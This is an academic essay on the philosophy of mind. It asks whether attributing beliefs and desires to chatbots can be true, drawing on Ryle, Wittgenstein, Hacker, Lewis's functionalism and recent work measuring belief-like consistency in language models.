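# Do Belief and Desire Need a Hidden Essence? Ryle, Wittgenstein and Mental-State Talk about Machines

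## What is claimed when someone says a machine believes or wants something

People describe machines in mental terms every day. When a scheduling assistant keeps sending reminders for the wrong day, a user will say, "The chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday," and colleagues understand at once what has gone wrong and how to fix it. Philosophers call this an attribution, a statement that credits someone or something with a belief, a desire, a piece of knowledge or an intention. They disagree about whether such attributions are ever literally true of a machine. Much of that disagreement predates chatbots, because it concerns what the same words mean when they describe people.

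For the report about Tuesday to be true, it may be enough that the chatbot behaves accordingly: it answers "Tuesday" to anyone who asks, sends its reminder on Monday evening, and warns that a dentist's appointment on Tuesday afternoon will clash. Or something inside it may also have to carry the information and produce that behaviour. Some would also require a conscious sense that the meeting is on Tuesday. A human secretary normally has all three, so in everyday talk we rarely have to decide which of them belief requires. We do have to decide for a chatbot, since it can behave this way while it remains doubtful whether it has the other two.

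A language model is an artificial neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

### Belief, desire and folk psychology

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The word doesn't imply faith or doubt, and a believer need not be thinking about the matter at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses deliberately mundane examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk.

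Belief and desire differ in what has to change when mind and world don't match. If the meeting is on Wednesday, the belief that it is on Tuesday is mistaken and ought to change. A desire that the meeting be on Tuesday is unsatisfied rather than mistaken, and whoever has it may try to get the meeting moved. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains it by saying that a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the desirer wants it.

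Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Anyone who knows that Jay wants to avoid Sally, and that Jay has just heard she will be at the party, expects Jay to stay at home. The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated this pattern as a rough law: if someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that they can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, they try to bring about Q. People reason about software in the same way. If an assistant "wants" its user to arrive on time and "believes" that only a reminder will ensure this, they expect it to send one.

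A disposition is a readiness to act or react in certain ways under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits in a dry cellar. Beliefs seem similar, since a secretary who believes that the meeting is on Tuesday still believes it while asleep. Robert Stalnaker defined both desire and belief entirely in terms of dispositions, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his definitions. Someone desires P if they are disposed to do things that would usually bring P about, provided that their beliefs are true. Someone believes P if they are disposed to do things that would usually get them what they want, provided that P and the rest of their beliefs are true.

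The definitions of belief and desire each refer to the other because a belief alone does not determine behaviour. A chatbot that answers "Tuesday" may believe that the meeting is on Tuesday and want to inform the user, or it may believe that the meeting is on Wednesday and want the user to miss it. People who test AI systems for deception already assume that the systems have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) observe in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, because whether a false answer is deceptive depends on what the system believes.

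### Like water or like a chair

Some words, such as "gold" and "water", name natural kinds, which are categories that exist in nature independently of our interests and whose members share features that support scientific generalisation. Something can resemble a member of a natural kind without being one. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and the rain is called "water" and is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Its chemical formula is different, and so long and complicated that Putnam abbreviates it as XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would conclude that it does not, because XYZ is not water.

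Saul Kripke argued for a companion claim that if water is H2O, then nothing could have been water without being H2O, even though chemists had to discover that water is H2O. In this sense, being H2O is the hidden essence of water, the underlying nature that makes something a member of the kind whatever it looks like on the surface. On Kripke and Putnam's account of reference, speakers attach a word to samples, and the word then refers to whatever those samples fundamentally are. People could therefore talk about water for thousands of years while holding quite wrong views about it.

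Chairs, by contrast, have no hidden essence for a laboratory to discover. They can be made of oak, steel or plastic, and nobody worries that the chairs in a shop might turn out not to be chairs. Yet chairs plainly exist. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks belief is similar. *Unreal Beliefs*, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski's introduction to a set of papers on Posłajko's book of the same name, summarizes his position as the claim that beliefs exist but are not real. We speak truly when we say that people have beliefs, just as we do when we call things chairs, but the word "belief" does not pick out a natural kind.

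"Belief" may work like "water" or like "chair". If it works like "water", human believers are the samples that fix what the word refers to, and a chatbot that matched them answer for answer might still not believe anything, just as XYZ resembles water but isn't water. Someone would have to find out what goes on in people when they believe things, and then look for the same in the machine. If "belief" works like "chair", no such discovery is needed, and the machine's insides matter only because they determine what it will do.

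Deciding whether belief has a hidden essence doesn't settle whether machines believe anything. If it has one, the essence might be something that both silicon and neurons can have, such as an inner representation that does a certain job. If belief instead depends on what a thing does, as being a chair does, a chatbot can still fail the test. It might answer "Tuesday" to one phrasing of a question and "Friday" to the next.

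Everyday usage still matters if belief turns out to be a natural kind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Deflating Deflationism* with the word "plant". Science has corrected the everyday notion (kelp is not a plant), but that notion still indicated roughly how broad a kind to look for. They argue that if speakers readily say that language models believe things, anyone who treats belief as a natural kind should at least try to find a kind that covers those cases, though they may not find one.

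### What usefulness can justify

Suppose that anyone who treats the chatbot as believing that there is a meeting on Tuesday predicts its reminders correctly. People then say that such talk is justified because it is useful, but this claim can mean three different things.

The most modest claim is that saying machines believe and want things is useful, whether or not it is true. We still say that the sun goes down, even though we know that the Earth is turning. Someone who talks about chatbots this way for practical reasons is not committed to any view of what chatbots are like.

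A much bolder claim is that describing a system this way is true because it is useful, and that there is no further fact behind the usefulness. On this view, if assuming that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough, then it has those beliefs and desires.

Usefulness can also be evidence that beliefs and desires exist as inner states. Fodor reasoned that predictions based on belief and desire are right too often to be luck, so these states probably exist inside the head and cause behaviour. On this view, attributing beliefs to a system could successfully predict its behaviour even if it had none.

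The difference shows when we look inside the machine. Suppose engineers trace the scheduling assistant's workings and find no single record of the meeting's date, only a patchwork of unrelated routines that happen to give matching outputs. It is still just as useful to say "it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday", and anyone who holds that successful description is all there is to believing can still say the assistant has the belief. But the inference from successful prediction to an inner state no longer holds. If the predictions start to fail instead, the practical user drops the phrase, and anyone who equates belief with successful description has to say that the assistant never had the belief or has lost it. Someone who used success as evidence of an inner state has lost some evidence, but can still wonder whether the state is there and something blocks its effects.

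Smolin and Wilder have measured how well attributing beliefs to language models predicts their answers. They tested a range of models in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 questions and decisions about each. From some of a model's answers about a case, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. A single number can encode almost anything if it can relate to behaviour in any way, so they required the relation to run in one direction. For example, a model more confident that a player is the werewolf could never be less likely to vote that player out. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent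 of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting the most capable models, and they expressly set aside what belief fundamentally is. This directly supports the practical claim. Someone who equates belief with successful description can conclude that these models believe things, at least about kidneys and werewolves. The result is weaker evidence for someone looking for an inner state, because the number is a statistical summary of a model's outputs, not a measurement of its internal workings.

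### The main positions

The philosophical positions differ over what the report "the chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday" needs in order to be true.

- Dispositionalists hold that it is true if the chatbot is ready to answer, remind and plan as though the meeting were on Tuesday. Gilbert Ryle is the usual ancestor here.
- Interpretivists hold that it is true if the best overall interpretation of the chatbot's behaviour includes that belief. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known defenders.
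- Functionalists look for a state with the right causal role, one that evidence about the meeting typically produces and that, together with desires and other beliefs, produces suitable behaviour. What the state is made of does not matter, any more than it matters whether a hard drive uses magnetic tape or lasers.
- Representationalists, Fodor among them, require an inner representation with the content that the meeting is on Tuesday. The system must also use it as believers do, for instance in drawing conclusions and making plans.
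- Eliminativists regard folk psychology as a radically false theory, and beliefs as no more real than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. On this view the report about the chatbot is false, and so is the same report about the secretary.
- Fictionalists compare attributions to storytelling: they are useful, but no belief need really exist for them to do their work. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies the idea of make-believe to chatbots in particular.

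These six views overlap. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and dispositionalism can be seen as a functionalism that considers only a belief's effects and ignores its causes. For machines, the distinction between superficialist views and other views matters more. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, uses "superficialism" for any view on which readily observed facts, rather than deep architecture, determine what someone believes. Dispositionalism and interpretivism are superficialist and Fodor's view is not, while functionalism can be either, depending on how much inner detail its causal roles include. Supporters and opponents of machine belief do not divide along this line, though. *AI Wellbeing* reviews theories from dispositionalism to representationalism and finds that almost all of them suggest that language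 agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both sides of the distinction by examining internal representations and dispositions to act.

The word "deflationism" is confusing here because writers use it in two nearly opposite senses. For Grzankowski and colleagues, a deflationist denies that language models have minds. When Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski write that beliefs exist "in a deflationary sense", they mean that attributions of belief can be true even though belief is not a natural kind, which makes it easier for a machine to qualify. A person can accept deflationism in one sense and reject it in the other. It is safer to use "a deflationary view of belief" for the claim that a true attribution needs no special kind of inner state, and "scepticism about machine belief"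 for the denial that machines have beliefs.

### Where consciousness comes in

Whether a machine believes that the meeting is on Tuesday seems to be a separate question from whether it has conscious experiences. People have most of their beliefs without any accompanying experience, as the sleeping secretary does. Grzankowski and colleagues build on this distinction. They think belief, desire and knowledge can be understood in undemanding ways that might apply to a language model, but they urge much more caution about consciousness.

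Other philosophers tie belief to experience. John Searle held that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious, so a machine without experience would have no beliefs. Schwitzgebel holds that a belief consists partly of dispositions to feel things, such as surprise on learning that the meeting was on Wednesday all along. He includes these feelings because we care about people's inner lives when we ask what they believe. On this view, a system with no experience could be a borderline believer at best.

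Schwitzgebel nevertheless expects that people will still need a word for what such systems do have, and proposes "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk. The term covers dispositions to behave and to infer, but not experience. A language model has the belief* that the meeting is on Tuesday if it would consistently say so when asked, and would often take this into account when it was relevant to something else it was writing.

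In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes these systems as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that the meeting is on Tuesday if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. Interpretivists would simply call this belief. Chalmers adds the prefix to leave open whether it is, so that people can discuss what a chatbot will do about the meeting without first agreeing on what belief is.

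## Evidence from ordinary usage: Ryle, Wittgenstein and the functionalist reply

People learn to use the word "believe" long before they know anything about brains. They say that a neighbour believes the shop is shut, notice when they are wrong about what the neighbour believes, and correct themselves. Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work shaped the philosophy of mind in mid-twentieth-century Britain, treated this everyday competence as evidence about what belief is. Both thought that philosophers who look for belief behind what people say and do have misunderstood a word they use correctly in everyday life.

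### Ryle and the category mistake

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes. On that picture, everyone has a body that other people can observe and a mind that only its owner can observe. Saying that someone believes something would then be reporting an episode in their private stream of consciousness, or a tendency for such episodes to occur. Ryle called this picture "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

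Ryle's argument against the picture of the mind as private starts from usage. If the picture were right, no teacher, biographer or friend could ever be sure that a remark about someone else's mind had any truth in it, because only that mind's owner could check. Yet people make such remarks all the time, generally get them right, and correct them when they don't. Ryle pointed out that philosophers wanted a theory of mental-state words because the words worked so well, so a theory on which they could not work must be mistaken.

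Ryle argued that philosophers had made a category mistake, which means treating facts of one logical type as though they belonged to another. A visitor to Oxford makes this mistake if he sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. He takes it for another building, when it is the way the places he has already seen are organised. Someone watching cricket for the first time makes the same mistake if he sees who bowls and who keeps wicket and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, so a fielder does not make a catch and then show team spirit as a separate act. Ryle thought that someone who has seen what a person says, does and is ready to do makes a similar mistake if he then asks where the believing is.

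These examples illustrate the charge but don't prove it. Someone can agree about universities and still think that belief is more like a car's engine, which is a further thing under the bonnet. The argument from usage also rules out less than Ryle sometimes suggests. It counts against inner states that nobody else could ever detect, but other people can detect brain states. Doctors diagnose infections from symptoms, and the infections are still inside the patient. Place (1999), in a survey of Ryle's work for the *Handbook of Behaviorism*, lists the category mistake and the ghost among Ryle's failures and the analysis of dispositional statements among his achievements.

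### Thin ice

Some dispositions, such as the brittleness of glass, show themselves in roughly one way, while others show themselves in many. A hard object resists bending, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who bumps into it and makes a ball bounce off. Ryle thought that nearly all the interesting dispositions of people are of this second kind, which philosophers now call many-track or multi-track. To show the particular pride of her heroine in *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to put her in many situations, because there is no one thing that such a person always does.

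Ryle's main example of a belief is that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this says so without hesitation, agrees with others who say it, objects to those who deny it, and draws conclusions from it. They also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. These varied responses belong together because one cannot properly describe any of them without mentioning the thin ice, which is what the person warns others about and shudders at.

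No single item on the list is decisive, and Ryle especially wanted to demote the one philosophers had favoured, a silent inner assertion made with a feeling of confidence. If we knew that a man regularly told himself, with conviction, that the earth is round, we would still not be satisfied that he believed it unless he also drew the right inferences and said and did the right things. If he did all that, we would be satisfied even if we knew that he never recited the sentence to himself. Spoken assertion is not decisive either. A skater may insist that the ice will hold, but he shows doubt if he keeps to the edge, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts. People judge what a chatbot believes largely by what it says, but by Ryle's standard that is only one item among many, and the others can outweigh it.

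Ryle classed "know" with words for skills and "believe" with words for motives and habits, and he supported this distinction from usage too. We ask how someone knows a thing but why someone believes it. Beliefs, like loyalties and habits, can be obstinate, wavering, fanatical or childlike, but none of these words fits knowledge. To know is to be equipped to get something right, whereas to believe is to have a tendency, which a person can have whether or not the belief is true.

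Ryle held that attributing a disposition licenses inferences, much as a scientific law does. He compared laws to season tickets because anyone who has a law can infer one fact from another, such as the speed of a pendulum's swing from its length. Statements about dispositions are tickets too, but each is valid only for a particular thing or person. Someone who knows that John Doe knows French can infer that he understood a telegram he read in French. Incidents such as his telephoning someone in French bear the statement out, but the statement itself does not report any incident, hidden or otherwise.

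Ryle anticipated the objection that something must be going on inside John Doe, even while he sleeps, to make it true that he knows French. He replied that we often know that people know French without discovering any such thing, and that discovering it would only entitle us to predictions we already make. He added that if every inference needed a hidden fact to support it, the inference to that hidden fact would need another, and so on without end.

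This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we must find the inner process before we may make the inference, but a weaker one to someone who accepts the inference and wants to know why it works. A chemist who explains what makes glass brittle is doing something other than licensing the prediction that it will break. Ryle's defenders reply that the chemist's discovery is no part of what we say when we call the glass brittle. Owens (2014) similarly argues that attributing a disposition does not pick out any particular internal state. In his view, philosophers who identify mental states with brain states repeat Descartes's error, since they still treat the mind as a causal system, now located in the brain.

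### Why Ryle was not a simple behaviourist

Philosophical behaviourism is the view that statements about minds amount to statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports the usual account, that Ryle offered this view in place of Descartes's. Ryle expected to be called a behaviourist and described the label as harmless.

It fits him badly, though. Ryle says that someone who believes the ice is thin is prone to shudder, to dwell on disasters in imagination and "to have certain feelings", as well as to warn others and skate carefully. He also wrote freely about silent thought. He held that it makes no important difference whether a man argues a case aloud or in his head, since the same standards of relevance and good order apply to both. Ryle couldn't tell whether the early behaviourists in psychology thought that thinking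 just is making certain noises and movements, or accepted a hidden inner life and merely declined to study it, but he thought them wrong either way. He objected to the idea that silent thought belongs to a second world and gives outward behaviour its intelligence.

Owens accordingly places Ryle at the root of a view on which a belief is a set of dispositions to act, think and feel. Schwitzgebel, in the same tradition, insists that a believer be disposed to feel surprise. Including feelings makes Ryle's account more demanding for a machine than its reputation suggests. A navigation system that warns of thin ice, plans routes around it and answers questions about it has many of the dispositions Ryle describes, but it doesn't shudder. Ryle never said how many of these dispositions could be missing before "believes" ceased to apply. He considered "knows French" vague but no less useful for it,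 so he probably would not have thought there was an exact number.

### Wittgenstein on states and processes

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) consists of short numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined objector. Wittgenstein wanted to remove the assumptions that make people think they need a theory of belief, and he does not offer one in the book.

Wittgenstein questions the assumption that everything we call by the same name must have something in common. In remarks 66 and 67 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he asks what all games share. They don't all involve competition, since patience is a card game for one and a child can throw a ball at a wall. They don't share skill either, or at least chess and tennis take different kinds. Games are connected by a network of overlapping similarities, like those between family members, some of whom share a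 build and others an eye colour. He compares such a concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which needs to run its whole length.

Wittgenstein's examples there are games and numbers, but he later says something similar about belief. When he sat down on his chair, he believed it would bear him, though he never thought about it collapsing. Someone who keeps believing in a friend despite everything the friend does may have to struggle constantly to do so. We use one verb for both. Wittgenstein remarks that another language might use several, and that its concepts might suit psychology better than ours. If he is right, our using one word may be no reason to expect an inner state common to all believing.

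Remark 308 concerns an even earlier step. We speak of mental "processes and states" and leave their nature undecided, supposing that we may learn more about them some day. Wittgenstein compares this seemingly innocent step to the decisive move in a conjuring trick, which the audience doesn't notice. It commits us to thinking of belief as a hidden process that we could understand better if we could observe it. When we then fail to find such a process, we seem forced to deny that people have mental lives, which nobody wants to do. In remark 571 he calls it a "misleading parallel" to say that psychology studies processes in the mind as physics studies processes in the physical world. Physicists observe the movements and electrical phenomena they study, whereas psychologists observe how people behave and do not observe their seeing and thinking in that sense.

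Wittgenstein rejects the use of an inner process as a model for how the word "remember" works, but he does not deny that anything goes on inside people. When his objector accuses him of being a behaviourist in disguise, he answers that to deny the mental process of remembering would be to deny that anyone ever remembers anything. He suggests that to understand what an opinion is, we should ask when we say that someone has reached or changed one. In remark 580 he similarly says that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria. A criterion here counts in favour of applying a word because of what the word means, not because of a discovered correlation. Criteria can mislead in a particular case, as when an actor groans, but someone who saw no connection between groaning and pain would not have understood the word "pain".

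Wittgenstein also doubts that an inner happening could be enough. He imagines sitting in his room, hoping that a friend will come and bring him some money, and asks whether one minute of this, isolated from its surroundings, would still be hope. He compares this to a coronation. In a country with no monarchy, where gold is the cheapest metal, the same movements with the same crown would have no dignity. If belief is like this, an exact copy of what goes on in a believer's head would not be a belief in every setting.

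In remark 308, Wittgenstein warns against this step, but he doesn't show that it is always a mistake. People took the same step with water, and chemists eventually found out what water was. Anyone who thinks that "belief" works like "water" takes the step deliberately. Wittgenstein's remarks on opinion and hope give his reasons for thinking that the mental case is different, and they show that we attribute beliefs on the basis of conduct and circumstances. But before chemistry, people also called something water on the basis of how it looked and where they found it.

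### Why "I believe" is not a report of an observation

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though it could easily be true. It may be raining while I sit in a windowless room and believe it is dry. Anyone else can say this about me without absurdity, and I can say it about myself in the past tense.

Wittgenstein used Moore's paradox, the puzzle of where this absurdity comes from, to argue against the idea that "I believe" describes something the speaker has noticed within. In a manuscript that *Moore’s Paradox and First-Person Authority* quotes, he supposes that "I believe it's going to rain" means that saying "It's going to rain" to myself gives me a feeling of assurance. The speaker could then add "and it's not going to rain" without any conflict, since one statement would be about the speaker's feelings and the other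 about the weather. But the combination is a kind of contradiction. He concludes that, in the first person and present tense, "I believe it's going to rain" has much the same use as "It's going to rain". "I believed it was going to rain", by contrast, is nothing like "It did rain".

Wittgenstein also observes that I can distrust my own senses but not my own belief. If a language had a verb meaning "to believe falsely", nobody could sensibly use it of themselves in the present tense. I don't find out what I believe by listening to myself talk, though that is partly how other people find out. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I ordinarily look at the sky.

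It is less clear what "I believe" adds to a plain assertion. Wittgenstein treats it as a way to assert something hesitantly, which he warns against confusing with asserting that one is hesitant. The philosopher Wolfgang Freitag accepts that many philosophers have followed Wittgenstein, but thinks Wittgenstein gives nothing close to a satisfactory explanation of how the phrase makes an assertion hesitant.

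The paradox supports a conclusion only about the phrase "I believe". When a chatbot produces the sentence "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday", we should not treat it as the result of self-inspection, any more than we do when a secretary says it. But the paradox does not show that belief isn't an inner state. A groan expresses pain rather than reporting an observation of it, and the pain may still be something happening in the nervous system. "I believe" could express an inner state in the same way, and "she believes" could then state that someone else is in that state.

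### Hacker's case against dispositions

Many followers of Wittgenstein reject Ryle's positive account, though readers often group the two philosophers together. P. M. S. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief* (2003), argues that believing something is not a feeling, a mental state or a disposition. He thinks dispositions come closest. Mental states such as cheerfulness or anxiety stop when we fall asleep and may return when we wake, and a telephone call can interrupt them. Beliefs, like dispositions, are not interrupted in this way. Hacker still rejects Ryle's view that beliefs are dispositions, for several reasons.

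Explaining an action by a disposition is different from explaining it by a belief. If we say that a man made an awkward remark because he is tactless, we treat the remark as typical of him. If we say that he took an umbrella because he believed it would rain, we give his reason for taking it. He can justify taking the umbrella by saying that it was going to rain, but not by saying that he tends to take umbrellas.

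Hacker also argues that someone can have a belief without the corresponding tendency to behave, or the tendency without the belief. Someone may read that Kublai Khan was married to a Nestorian Christian, believe it, and forget it before it has affected anything. Someone else may believe a thing and be sworn to secrecy about it. Prudent people in Stalin's Russia habitually behaved as if he were a benevolent leader, and foxes behave as if protein were nutritious, though they have no beliefs about protein. Moore's paradox illustrates the difference. It makes sense to say "I tend to behave as if Stalin were benevolent, but he isn't", but not "I believe Stalin is benevolent, but he isn't".

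Some of these objections are less damaging than others. Hacker often uses "disposition" in its ordinary sense of a trait of temperament, such as irritability, which no one can have for only ten seconds. Ryle used the word more broadly, so it could cover a short-lived disposition like that of the reader of the fact about Kublai Khan, who would have given the right answer if asked at that moment. A prudent Russian behaved in the approved way in public but drew other conclusions in private and felt no admiration, so he fit Ryle's long list of dispositions poorly. The objection about reasons is harder to answer, because a belief can be right or wrong and its content can serve as a premise, and it isn't obvious how either could be true of a bundle of tendencies.

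Hacker recommends looking at how we use the verb "believe". He does not propose another category for belief and sees no reason to expect one. A speaker can use "I believe" to signal that their evidence falls short of certainty, to pass on hearsay (as in "I believe you have a beautiful garden", said before seeing it), or to take a firm stand. Although Hacker denies that belief is a disposition, he does not go back to treating it as an inner state, since he agrees that we tell what people believe by what they say and do. Wittgenstein once wrote that believing is "a kind of disposition", but he immediately asked how, in that case, he recognises his own disposition, since he doesn't study himself from outside as others study him.

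### How much weight they put on usefulness

People who defend talk of machine belief as a useful way of speaking sometimes appeal to Ryle or Wittgenstein. Neither held that an attribution is true because it is useful.

For Ryle, statements about dispositions are useful because they license predictions and explanations, and he thought that anyone who wanted more from them was looking for a ghost in the machine. But such statements can still be unwarranted. He imagines a drunk chess player who makes one brilliant move. The spectators put it down to luck if his other moves break the rules, if he would not repeat this one in the same position, and if he could not say what threat it answered. Whether he was being clever depends on what he could and would have done, not on whether it is convenient to treat him as a strong player, for instance to keep him happy.

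Wittgenstein says that language is an instrument, and that its concepts are instruments that express and direct our interests. This is a claim about why we have the concept of belief rather than some other, much as we might explain why carpenters measure in millimetres. Once we have the unit, a plank either is or isn't 900 millimetres long. Similarly, whether a particular person holds a particular opinion depends on whether the criteria are met in the circumstances, not on whether it is convenient to say so.

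Ryle and Wittgenstein both appeal to patterns in what people say, do and would do, and both hold that such patterns can make an attribution correct without our discovering anything further. This view of belief is deflationary, but it still leaves plenty of room for mistaken attributions. The idea that usefulness alone is enough to make an attribution correct came later.

### The umbrella objection

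In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each published an objection that many philosophers came to regard as fatal to behaviourism. They argued that a belief cannot be defined by behaviour alone, because how a person acts on it also depends on what that person wants. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella when going out if they want to stay dry, but someone who loves walking in the rain will leave the umbrella at home while believing the same thing.

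We can repair the definition by adding "if he wants to stay dry", but "wants" is another mental word. If we define wanting to stay dry by behaviour, we have to say something like "takes an umbrella when he believes that it is raining", which uses the belief we were trying to define. Further repairs add more mental terms, since the person must also believe that the umbrella isn't broken and must not care more about having both hands free. No belief determines behaviour by itself. Hacker, who is himself unsympathetic to inner causes, makes the same observation against Ryle, noting that if all we know is that someone believes it will rain this afternoon, we can't say what he will do unless we also know his goals.

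Ryle's defenders can answer that he was describing how concepts we already have are related, not offering the kind of definition that the objection attacks. He stated this aim at the start of his book and called these relations the concepts' logical geography. Such a description can explain belief and desire partly in terms of each other. His account of the thin ice is full of mental words, such as imagining, objecting and warning. It also includes the desire that the objection says is missing, because he writes that someone who knows the ice is thin will act in the ways he describes if that person also cares whether it is thin or thick.

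This reply succeeds, but it limits what Ryle's account can do. If Ryle was only tracing connections between mental words, he has not explained how to find out whether those words apply to a thing at all. This hardly matters with people, because we already assume that they have both beliefs and desires, and we use what we know of one to work out the other. With a chatbot, we are unsure whether it has either.

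### Lewis's definition of mental terms

Functionalists took a different lesson from the umbrella example, which is that if belief and desire can't be defined one at a time, they can be defined together. David Lewis devised the method and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). He treated everyday psychology as if it were a scientific theory that had introduced words like "belief" and "desire" to explain what people do. Its statements are platitudes everyone knows about how things around us affect our mental states, how mental states affect one another and how they lead to action.

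A toy version with one belief and one desire shows how it works. Let the whole of everyday psychology be these three statements:

1. Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes normally causes the belief that it is raining.
2. Putting on a new suit normally causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together normally cause a person to pick up an umbrella on the way out, and neither does so without the other.

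We can now replace the two mental terms with variables, *x* for the belief and *y* for the desire. The resulting condition, *T*(*x*, *y*), is that rain in front of the eyes causes *x*, a new suit causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together, but not separately, cause the person to pick up an umbrella. This condition contains no mental words.

The theory then becomes the claim that there are states *x* and *y* for which *T*(*x*, *y*) holds. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who devised the technique. Each mental term now has a definition. A person believes that it is raining if there are an *x* and a *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*), and the person is in *x*. A person desires to stay dry if there are an *x* and a *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*), and the person is in *y*. Lewis also required that only one pair of states fit, so that "the belief" refers to something definite.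 He allowed that the pair need only fit most of the platitudes, since some may be false.

The circularity is gone, although belief and desire still depend on each other. Similarly, neither *x* + *y* = 10 nor *x* − *y* = 4 fixes the value of *x* on its own, but together they make *x* seven and *y* three. In the toy theory, the first two statements distinguish the belief from the desire by giving each a different cause. The third can't distinguish them because it treats them exactly alike.

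Lewis compared this to a detective who tells listeners that three people, X, Y and Z, carried out a murder, and describes what each of them did. The listeners learn about the roles before they know who filled them. If they then discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, it follows that they are X, Y and Z. Lewis argued that, in the same way, if the belief that it is raining is by definition whatever fills a certain causal role, and physiologists find that a certain neural state fills it, then the belief is that neural state. Scientists would therefore have no choice about identifying mental states with brain states, whereas other philosophers had presented this as a choice they would make for the sake of simplicity.

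Here Lewis disagrees with Ryle, for whom it is enough that the person would pick up an umbrella in the right conditions. Lewis requires two real states, one caused by the rain and the other by the suit, that jointly cause the hand to reach for the umbrella. The scheduling assistant that is only a patchwork of unrelated routines might satisfy Ryle if its behaviour were varied and consistent enough, but it would not satisfy Lewis unless something in it filled the causal role.

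But he allows different things to fill the role. It could be filled by a pattern of neural activity in a person and by something electronic in a machine. Lewis later imagined a Martian whose pain consists in the inflation of small cavities in its feet. On this view, belief differs from water as Putnam understood it, because a state that did everything in a machine that the belief in rain does in us would be that machine's belief in rain, whatever it was made of.

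The toy theory is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an engineer wires two switches in series to a motor by the front door. A rain sensor closes one, a tag in a new suit closes the other, and when both are closed the motor holds out an umbrella. With small changes to the wording, *T* is true of this device, but nobody would say it has a belief. The real list of platitudes is far longer. People who believe that it is raining also say so when asked, close the windows, expect the pavement to be wet and change their minds if they see that it is dry, and the same state has to be involved in all of this. How hard it is for a machine to meet Lewis's definition depends almost entirely on how much goes into the list.

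Whether a machine fills the role of belief also depends on who specifies that role. Lewis took the roles of mental states from platitudes that every competent speaker already knows, and so from the meanings of the words, which is why his position is called analytic functionalism. Psychofunctionalists take the roles from the best scientific psychology instead. Their role for belief might include how long people take to retrieve a fact from memory, which facts interfere with which, and what errors people typically make in reasoning. A machine could match all the platitudes and still fail to match details like these.

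The two versions of functionalism also disagree about whether belief has a hidden essence. Analytic functionalists think it doesn't, because the role that defines belief is common knowledge. Only the states that fill that role are hidden, and they vary from one kind of believer to another. Psychofunctionalists think belief has a nature that ordinary speakers don't know and scientists have to discover, though it would be a form of organisation rather than a material such as H2O.

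### What usage can and cannot settle

Philosophers often say that functionalism kept what was worth keeping in Ryle. It certainly kept his evidence, since Lewis's platitudes are facts about what ordinary speakers accept. That evidence can defeat a theory of belief. We credit sleeping people with thousands of beliefs, which is a serious objection to the claim that believing is a conscious episode. The skater at the edge of the pond is a counterexample to the claim that a sincere-sounding assertion is enough for belief. Usage also shows that people can be fully competent with the word "belief" while knowing nothing of what goes on inside a believer, so such knowledge can't be part of understanding the word.

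Even if people apply the word "belief" without looking inside anyone, something inside may still be part of what the word refers to. Even the most careful study of how people used the word "water" in 1700 would have revealed nothing about hydrogen, though on Kripke and Putnam's account the word already referred to H2O. A follower of Ryle may say that the cases differ, because people were prepared to let chemists correct them about water, but nobody who had lived with a man for twenty years would trust a brain scan over that experience on whether he believes the shop is shut. The follower may be right, but this is a prediction about what people would say in a situation hardly anyone has faced, and how they talk now is weak evidence for it.

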